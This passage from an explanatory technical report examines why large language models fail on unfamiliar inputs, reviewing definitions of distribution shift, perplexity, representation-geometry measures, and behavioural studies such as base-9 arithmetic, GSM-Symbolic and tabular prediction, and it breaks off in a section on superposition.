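# Why large language models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the geometry of their representations is the cause

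## What out-of-distribution and representation geometry mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and it can then do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It can also fail after a trivial change to the input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that single-character typos in exam questions lower the scores of several models, including one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the same distribution as the training data in-distribution (ID).

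A language model encodes its input as long lists of numbers, which we can treat as points in a space. One proposed explanation for the model's failures on unfamiliar inputs is that it fails where these points are badly arranged, for instance crowded together or spread along too few directions. Rival explanations attribute the failures to what the training data contain or what training rewards. Comparing these explanations requires definitions of "out-of-distribution" and "geometry", and the first is harder to define.

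### From text to vectors

A large language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates.

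After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's hidden state, which is a vector, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Information from the input can affect the prediction only if it is in that final vector, so the arrangement of these vectors is a sensible place to look for the cause of failures on unfamiliar inputs.

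### Kinds of distribution shift

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, define a distribution shift as a difference in the joint probability p(x, y) between training and test data, where x is an input and y is the correct output. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), either factor can change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. In label shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, but the correct outputs change. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In full shift, both factors change. The failures discussed here mostly involve covariate shift, where the task is the same but the inputs are unfamiliar.

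Text can be out-of-distribution in several ways. Its spelling or word order may be new while its meaning stays the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) rewrites factual statements with typing errors, and also in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). The topic may also be new, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, an example from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021).

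A subtler case is a new combination of known parts. Suppose one training document contains the sentence "Ada's mother is Berta" and an unrelated one contains "Berta works at a bank." To answer "Where does Ada's mother work?", the model must combine two facts that no training text connects. An input may also just be longer than the training examples. Hupkes and colleagues describe translation experiments in which researchers moved the longer sentences into the test set to create this difference in length.

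An input can resemble the training data in some ways and not others. For example, a badly misspelt sentence about the capital of France has unfamiliar spelling but very familiar content. Describing an input as "out-of-distribution" is therefore incomplete without saying how it differs from the training data.

### Why the training distribution is hard to pin down

Calling an input out-of-distribution requires knowing the training distribution. This is known for a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled images, but outsiders have to guess it for a model trained on much of the internet, because its makers usually keep the data private. Hupkes and colleagues created a category called "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without verifying it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and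 out-of-distribution inputs as blurry for models trained on such broad web data.

Even when a model's training data are public, it can be hard to tell whether a test problem is new to the model, because the data may contain the same task in a different form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that restate a test item's task in other words or supply its key idea. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set of competitive programming. For example, one exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method, with hardly a line in common.

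These figures could be too low or too high. The team searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so they probably missed many duplicates. But a language model judged the pairs, and in a hand-checked sample it accepted up to 5.5% of those that were not duplicates. With a hundred or more candidates per problem, that error rate could produce false matches, so the team had a second model recheck the flagged pairs. Even if the true shares are much lower, a benchmark that looks new can be in-distribution in the respect that matters most.

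### Stand-ins for unfamiliarity

Without access to the real distribution, researchers measure something else and hope that it tracks unfamiliarity. The usual choice is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to the model itself. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the tokens before it. If a two-token text gets the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model had faced four equally likely options each time. Haller and colleagues reason that a model which fits its training data well should assign low probability to text unlike those data, and their check against word-sequence counts in one open corpus bore this out.

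Perplexity detects some shifts far better than others. Arora and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to one dataset and tested whether its perplexity could identify texts from another dataset. They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random OOD text gets a higher perplexity than a random ID text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

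Perplexity distinguished familiar data (short film reviews) from unfamiliar data (Yelp reviews of businesses) with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was only 0.60 for news stories from familiar and unfamiliar categories, while the confidence of an ordinary classifier reached 0.79. The shift from film to Yelp reviews, which perplexity detected almost perfectly, did not reduce the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the film reviews. The classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4% against 93.8%). Perplexity can also miss odd text that is repetitive, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

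Low perplexity does not guarantee a right answer either. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this for the task of copying strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with the usual kinds of position encoding can copy ever longer strings of some pattern with near-certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly at almost the lowest possible perplexity. For example, the model's predictions for a long row of zeros and for the same row with a one at the end converge as the rows lengthen, so it eventually writes a zero in place of the one. Perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens, so one wrong token among thousands barely changes it.

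Related scores use token probabilities to estimate whether a model saw a particular document in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applied such scores to the statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, including for one open model whose training corpus could be searched for these documents. The scores sorted the documents by era and type, but among documents of the same type and year, the one score checked against the corpus did not separate those it contained from those it lacked.

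Using the model's own probabilities is also somewhat circular. A text may get a high perplexity because the training data lacked anything like it, or because the model learned poorly from plenty of similar examples. Testing whether data coverage explains a failure requires distinguishing these two causes.

We can avoid this circularity by counting how often an input's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, occur in the training corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that makes such queries fast over more than a trillion tokens. The method can't be used for models with closed training data, and it only matches exact wording, so an input with a count of zero may still pose a task that the corpus contains in other words. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran a standard filter for shared 13-grams over their semantic duplicates, it caught 6% of those from CodeForces and 0.1% of those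 from MBPP.

The cleanest way to ensure that an input is new to a model is to keep it out of the training data on purpose. Suresh and colleagues trained a small variant of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelling is almost certainly new to that model. On a much larger scale, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They gave a series of such models Python exercises, with a few sample programs in the prompt. The models solved some, but every correct answer was a simple one-liner or a small edit of a sample.

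This kind of control has drawbacks. A tiny model may fail for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. Talkie is bigger, but its filter let through some text from after 1930. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one reproduces some details of the Second World War. Its data are also poor because old print has to be converted to text by character recognition. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from the output of conventional recognition software as from human transcriptions. Talkie does worse than a matching model trained on modern web text, and dropping the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with unfamiliar subjects.

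"Shift" can also refer to task difficulty, as it mostly does in the measurements in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares easy with hard mathematics problems, questions with ten answer options against the same questions with twenty, contexts that agree with what the model has learned against contexts that contradict it, and short contexts with long ones. Jin and colleagues grant that difficulty has no single rigorous definition for language models, partly because the pretraining data are opaque. Difficulty and unfamiliarity can easily differ, since a famous olympiad problem is hard even though it appears all over the web, and adding two small numbers in a newly invented notation is easy even though the notation appears nowhere. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues do control the training data, using a small model that learns an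 artificial network of facts. There they use unfamiliarity to stand for difficulty, by testing the model on unseen combinations of rules.

### The convex hull

One could also try to define OOD by geometry alone, treating each training example as a point. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the triangle with those corners, including its interior. A new example counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside, and one might naturally expect the failures to occur outside.

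Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that nearly everything is extrapolation under this definition. They start from a theorem about random points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. Substituting d = 100 directly into this formula gives a threshold of about eleven trillion points, and d = 512 gives one above 10^74. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the intuition that in high dimensions almost all of a body's volume lies near its boundary, so nearly every point is extreme in some direction.

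Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 coordinates that a trained image network computes for each picture and kept a random 30. In those 30 coordinates, the hull of the training images contained 14% of test images of handwritten digits, about 1% of ImageNet photographs, and no CIFAR images. Restoring the other coordinates cannot raise these shares.

But these test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and good classifiers classify most of them correctly. A definition that puts almost every ordinary test case outside the boundary therefore cannot separate failures from successes. Balestriero and colleagues draw that conclusion themselves and call for a better geometrical definition.

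Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that they had measured in the wrong space. Compressing the 128-unit last hidden layer of small image classifiers to between four and eight dimensions left their accuracy almost intact, and nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. The networks can therefore still be described as interpolating. But with sixteen dimensions, where about half the test images fell inside the hull, distance to the nearest training example predicted errors more reliably than hull membership did. The networks were prone to misclassify images inside the hull that were far from any training example, and they usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to a training example. Both sides of the dispute therefore abandon the hull as a predictor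 of failure. Distance to the training data is a better predictor, at least for small image classifiers, though it is a matter of degree and depends on the space in which it is measured.

### Measuring the geometry

Representation geometry is the arrangement of a model's hidden states, as measured by the distances and angles between them, the number of directions they vary along, and how well they cluster or separate.

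Top-k energy is the share of a vector's squared length that comes from its largest k per cent of coordinates. For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The largest 25% of the coordinates is just the 3, so the Top-25% energy is 9/12 = 0.75. For (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 1/4 = 0.25, the lowest value possible. A higher value means a sparser vector, with its squared length concentrated in fewer coordinates. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change the Top-k energy, but rotating the vector can. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) can be rotated to (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length but a Top-25% energy of 1.

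Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix, such as a stack of hidden states, uses substantially. It is computed from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Two equal singular values give exactly 2, while a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives about 1.38 because the second direction contributes little. Unlike Top-k energy, effective rank does not change under rotation.

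*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) computes effective rank mainly for the unembedding matrix, which is part of the model's weights and so does not vary with the input. The paper divides effective rank by its largest possible value, so the two examples above become 1 and 0.69. In the paper's models, this number shows little correlation with the effective rank of the final hidden states, so a finding about one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

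Researchers use other tools to study what information the hidden states contain. A probe is a small classifier that they fit to hidden states to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If a linear probe, which draws a flat boundary through the space, reaches a high AUC, true and false statements lie mostly on different sides of that boundary.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for 4,096 dimensions. Such a large dictionary makes sense if the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The quantities of interest are how many features a hidden state needs and how much of it they fail to rebuild.

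"Sparse" has two meanings here, and a vector can be sparse in one sense but not the other. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is as dense as possible by Top-k energy, but an SAE needs only one feature to reconstruct it if its dictionary has a feature pointing in exactly that direction.

### Three causal readings

If hidden states change shape and errors become more common as inputs become less familiar, there are at least three possible explanations.

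Geometry may be an independent cause of failure, meaning that the model errs because of some feature of how its vectors are arranged that the data and training objective do not determine. If so, two models trained on the same data with the same objective but with different geometry should fail at different rates, and changing only the geometry should change the failures.

Geometry may instead mediate the effect of another cause. Thin data coverage, or an objective that rewards the wrong thing, would leave the hidden states badly arranged, and that arrangement would produce the errors. Changing the geometry should change the failures whether geometry is the original cause or a mediator, so that experiment can't distinguish the two. Changing the data or the objective can. If geometry is a mediator, better data or a better objective should improve the geometry and reduce the failures together,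 and most of that reduction should disappear if the geometry could be held fixed.

Alternatively, the geometry may only be a marker of failure. Unfamiliar inputs would then disturb the hidden states and cause errors through separate paths, so the geometry could predict failure very well even though correcting it would not reduce errors. We would also expect to find the supposedly harmful geometry in models that work. Kulkarni and colleagues report a case like this. Earlier researchers had blamed low effective rank for the decline of some small models late in training, but Kulkarni and colleagues trained a small model with low effective rank that did not decline.

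Even a strong correlation cannot show which of the three possibilities is true. Interventions can, but clean ones are rare because almost any change to a hidden state also changes the information in it. Some changes to the geometry also have no effect on predictions. If we rotate every final hidden state and rotate the unembedding matrix to match, the Top-25% energy of a vector may go from 0.25 to 1, but all the model's predictions stay exactly the same. The value of Top-k energy in the final layer therefore cannot itself make a prediction wrong, though it may well be a sign of something that does.

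The second reading also changes what counts as evidence, because coverage and geometry can both contribute to the same failure. Extra training data may fix a failure by improving how the hidden states are arranged. A failure that can be fixed by adjusting the geometry directly may still have been caused by gaps in the data.

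## Behavioural tests on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to study failure on unfamiliar inputs is to change one aspect of a task and compare accuracy before and after. Researchers don't need access to hidden states, so they can test closed commercial models as easily as open ones. Such tests show how large a failure is and which change to the input triggers it. Many of the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024, and a good number no longer hold for newer models.

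### Altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of eleven tasks that language models did fairly well, while keeping the general method of solution the same. The simplest case is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. The prompt states the base, so only the input is unusual, which makes this a covariate shift.

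GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered 98.2% of the sums correctly in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9 when prompted to think step by step. To check whether it was ignoring the instruction about the base, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18), and it got 90% of these right. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for all five bases.

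| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no examples in the prompt | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, which are further from base 10 but which programmers often use. This pattern fits an explanation based on training data coverage better than one based on distance from base 10. The results for guitar chords were more mixed. Accuracy mostly fell as the tuning moved further from standard, but among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on the one that guitarists often use.

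Other tasks showed drops of similar size. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that list elements are numbered from 1 instead of 0. It judged the legality of chess openings with 87.8% accuracy, which fell to 53.6% when the knights and bishops were swapped, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 only recites. Most of its scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on the altered version. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, though that hardly explains a gap of 60 points.

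### Reworded school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school-level word problems that developers have long tested their models on. The questions are widely available online, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways, keeping the solution steps the same.

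Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the size of the drop varied a lot. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and an early Mistral 7B model fell from 42.0% to 30.5%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Some of these drops may be due to chance. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a six-point drop for any one model isn't strong evidence of a real difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance by treating the score on the original questions as exact. Other researchers objected that this score also comes from a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues grant in an appendix that the drops they found are not significant under a test that accounts for this.

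The larger effects came from changing more than names and numbers. Adding two clauses, which also added steps to the solution, lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, stayed at about 93%. The most famous result came from adding irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks a given number of kiwis on each of three days, and five of Sunday's "were a bit smaller than average". Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match a question to similar ones from training, in which every number mattered.

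A simpler explanation is that many of the remarks were ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two Claude models. The original irrelevant remarks were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as far as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. It excluded, for instance, a remark that the bags in a problem "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season. On those 117, accuracy dropped by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This held even for the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress in the models can't explain the smaller drop.

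But the filter was a language model too, and it may have removed the remarks that confuse language models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the remarks when it did the sorting, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drop disappeared with either filter. Unclear wording also doesn't easily explain the kiwi problem, since a small kiwi is plainly still a kiwi. Even so, much of the original drop probably came from how models read unclear questions, and looking for a fault in their hidden states to explain that part would be a mistake.

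### Which failures have lasted

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend of the effect against release date and compared the trend's value for September 2026 with the original effect. They count a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains, so a claim of a 60-point gap would expire once the gap shrank to 12 points.

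Of the 50 claims, 22 have expired, 17 have weakened, 8 persist and 3 have strengthened. The expired claims include failures at arithmetic in other bases, counting letters and finding facts in the middle of a long text. Claims about two failures that matter later in this report have only weakened. The first is failure on two-hop questions, such as where Ada's mother works, which require a model to combine two separate facts. The second is the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't name A when asked about B.

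Newer models may have overcome the failures that writing out steps can fix, such as errors in base-9 addition and letter counting, because they write out far more steps than GPT-4 did. Two-hop questions and reversed facts may remain difficult because they depend on what a model can recall from its weights, and writing out steps doesn't help much if the model can't recall the fact. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and it doesn't explain some other claims that no longer hold, such as the claim that models give up correct answers when a user objects.

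An expired claim is still evidence about the older models, but its expiry rules out explanations on which the failure is permanent. If the geometry of hidden states caused GPT-4's errors in base 9, either that geometry has since improved or newer models avoid the errors despite it. Claims about "language models" also tend to keep circulating after the models they were based on have been replaced. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on the study, gives the example of a journal article from April 2026 that compares students with generative AI in general, based on answers from GPT-4o.

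### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Average accuracy can also hide failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, some in text and some about pictures, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to 18 models several times and measured how often a model consistently solved all four variants in a family across repeated runs.

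The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family at least some of the time, but only 85.8% of the families consistently. Across the 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least sometimes and the share it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some gap would appear even if errors fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. And 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, so the exam is weaker evidence about text.

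A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which a single score doesn't show. The prompt's hidden states are the same in both runs, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but the model samples different tokens from its probabilities. The geometry of those hidden states may still matter because it helps determine how probable a wrong token is, but it can't explain why one run succeeded and the other failed.

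### New answers to familiar kinds of question

Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians could not, so it may seem strange to worry about sums in base 9. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of the problems concerns R(3, 3, …, 3), with k threes. This is the smallest number of points for which, if every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours, some three points must be joined by lines of a single colour. For two colours it is 6. OpenAI's result is that the number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

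No training text can have contained this proof, since nobody had found one. But the question fits on one line of standard notation, and mathematicians have published on it for decades, so models have probably seen many statements of it, along with partial results and the usual approaches. The input is therefore familiar in wording and subject, and only the answer is new. A sum in base 9, by contrast, is easy to answer but rare in form.

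An answer can be new even when the input is familiar, so finding a new answer doesn't by itself count against a theory about unfamiliar inputs. For example, a theory that hidden states become disordered when inputs are unlike the training data doesn't predict that a model will fail on a well-known open problem.

A proof may, however, combine known ideas in a way that no training text does, which would make it out-of-distribution in that respect. While working on a proof, a model also takes everything it has written so far as input, which may lead it far from any published argument. It is hard to say how far without the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found close relatives of most of the test problems they searched for, so the steps of a new proof may not be new.

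### One problem in three notations

Most of the tests so far change several things at once. Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, tried to change only the form of a problem. ("Representation" in their title means the problem's notation, not a hidden state.) They wrote 158 school geometry problems in three equivalent versions. For a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12, the Euclidean version describes the triangle in words, and the coordinate version gives its corners as points such as (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12). The vector version gives two sides as vectors, and the task is to find half the length of their cross product. The area is 30 in each case.

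Nearly all of the eleven models did worst or close to worst on the vector versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of the Euclidean versions and 46% of the vector versions, the largest gap in the study. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4.4% of the problems in all three forms. The vector versions are longer and have more symbols, but for eight of the models the form still made a significant difference after Jawandhia and colleagues controlled for length and number of symbols.

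Jawandhia and colleagues then told six of the models to rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the vector versions rose from 45% to 97%. They take this as evidence that the stronger models could already solve the problems but were hindered by the notation.

Conversion accounts for only part of the improvement. Gemini's accuracy also rose by 37 points, from 58% to 95%, on the Euclidean versions, which need no rewriting, perhaps because the new procedure gives the model two passes at each problem. Conversion itself adds closer to 15 points, which is about the size of the original gap. Claude Haiku shows the same pattern, with a gain of 50 points on vectors and 34 on the Euclidean versions.

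The scoring also has a problem. Jawandhia and colleagues prove that a model can't be correct on all three versions of a problem more often than it gives the same answer to all three, because three correct answers to one problem must agree. Yet the results after conversion break this rule for five of the six models. Claude Haiku, for example, is correct on all three versions in 91.8% of cases but gives matching answers in only 74.1%. Perhaps the scoring accepted "1/2" and "0.5" as equally correct but counted them as different answers. It's hard to trust a comparison of scores before and after conversion until someone explains this discrepancy.

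The gap between the notations doesn't depend on the conversion experiment, and it narrows down the possible causes. A model that solves a problem in words but fails on the same problem in vectors cannot lack the relevant geometry. It may have had too little training on vectors, which textbooks introduce later and which probably appear less often in training data. It may also make arithmetic errors, since the vector method for the triangle takes about twenty operations, while the Euclidean method takes one multiplication and a halving.

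### Tables with many columns

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied a task on which language models perform worse than decades-old methods. The prompt contains a table with rows of numbers and a label for each row, such as "ill" or "healthy", followed by rows without labels. The model has to fill in the missing labels. The main experiments use Claude Opus 4.6, which had to answer in a single response, without running code.

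The researchers first checked whether Claude already knew the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the prompt, then asked Claude to label those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't name a class it has never seen, so it should score zero. Claude labelled the famous iris and breast cancer datasets almost perfectly, so it must have memorised them. After this and other checks, 11 of the 19 datasets remained.

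Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible causes of failure, one at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Even with the classes fully apart, Claude gets only 40% of the way from the simplest guess to full accuracy |
| Plain text hides the columns | Add a column that contains the answer, among up to 60 others | Claude finds and copies it almost perfectly |
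| The numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Claude must label too many rows at once | Send a half or a quarter of the rows at a time | No effect |
| The table has too many columns | Mix the original columns into a smaller or larger number of new ones | Accuracy falls as the number of columns grows |

In the last test, each new column is a random weighted sum of the original columns. Adding more of these columns preserves more of the original information, so a good method should improve or at least stay level. The eight classical methods did so, but Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label.

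In a second, cleaner version of the test, Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded artificial two-column datasets to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. This left the information in the data unchanged. Claude's accuracy still dropped quickly, while every classical method held steady or improved.

On data with two columns, Claude labels new points much as a simple method that predicts from nearby labelled points would. That method, the best-fitting of the classical methods, matched 91.6% of Claude's answers. On the real datasets, most of which have more columns, none of 252 classical methods matched more than 64.8%.

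"Dimensionality" here means the number of columns in the table, not a property of hidden states, so the result does not by itself establish a geometric cause. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not examine the model's internals, and they leave the mechanism open. Claude's hidden states may fail to keep similar rows close together when the rows are long. The difficulty may also come from the number of calculations. Comparing each pair of rows takes two differences when the table has two columns and 64 when it has 64. Finding and copying a column, which Claude does well at any width, requires no such calculation. The mixed columns also hold meaningless numbers of a kind that real tables rarely contain, though so do the narrow tables on which Claude succeeds.

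Garnelo and Czarnecki also found the decline with more columns in only one model, because they tested a second, Qwen3, only on tables with two columns. They had earlier written the white paper for a rival model built specially for tables, so they have some stake in the result. A model that can run code can instead apply one of the classical methods.

### Different causes of the same drop

GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell from 98.2% to 38.6% when the base changed from ten to nine, and there are at least three possible explanations. The geometric one is that the hidden state for a sum in base 9 lies so close to the hidden state for the same digits in base 10 that the final layer can't separate them and produces the base-10 answer. Another is that GPT-4's training data contained too few sums in base 9 for it to learn to carry at nine reliably. GPT-4 may also have learned the method but made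 a mistake while writing out the steps, generating a wrong token early on and then building on it. Any of these would produce a large drop, so the score of 38.6% doesn't help to distinguish between them.

Further behavioural tests can make some explanations more or less likely. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 to 88.4% without changing its weights, so the network must have been able to do most of these sums already. This is evidence against the idea that its training lacked the skill altogether. The training may still have covered the skill thinly, because a model may need examples before it can use a skill it has rarely practised. The result is also compatible with a geometric explanation, since the examples change the hidden states of all later tokens and may move the representations of base 9 and base 10 apart.

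Running the same sum repeatedly helps to identify slips. If GPT-4 gave the right answer on half of its attempts, it would be able to use the right method, and the choice of tokens would partly explain its errors. If it gave the same base-10 answer every time, a slip would be unlikely, but the geometric account and the data account would both still be possible.

Conversion has the same limitation. Rewriting a vector problem in Euclidean form gives the model a more common kind of text and also changes its hidden states. Accuracy may rise because of either change, or because the more common text changes the hidden states, and no score can distinguish between these explanations.

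## Theories of how geometry could cause failure

A geometric explanation is testable only if it predicts more than a drop in scores, such as which inputs will fail or what would repair them. Researchers have described several mechanisms in enough detail to make such predictions, and for most of them a calculation also shows where the mechanism stops being plausible.

### Interference between overlapping features

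Many researchers think of a hidden state as a sum of features, where each feature is a property of the input with its own direction in the space. The hidden state for a French text about football would then be roughly a "French" vector plus a "football" vector. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. The directions overlap slightly, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference.

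"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, so some features interfered with each other. This worked only with a ReLU at the output, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes small amounts of interference.

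*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so the overlap between any two is −1/2. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the readings for the three features are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and the recovery is exact. If the first two are both active at strength 1, their readings are 1/2 each instead of 1. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and the hidden state is the same as if none were active. If no training example contained two of these features together, the network would make no errors in training but would fail on inputs that combined them.

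In a larger space, we can estimate the interference statistically. The overlap between two random unit directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. If k features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add noise with a variance of about k/d to each reading, so the noise is typically about √(k/d). The table uses 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, and 65,536 features, the size of the sparse autoencoder described earlier. A feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5.

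| Active features | Noise on one reading | Absent features that read as present, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 45 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 770 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 5,000 |

The number of active features matters much more than the number stored. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are present. If the network stores m features in random directions and k are active, it can get every pair right once d exceeds about

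k · (3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))².

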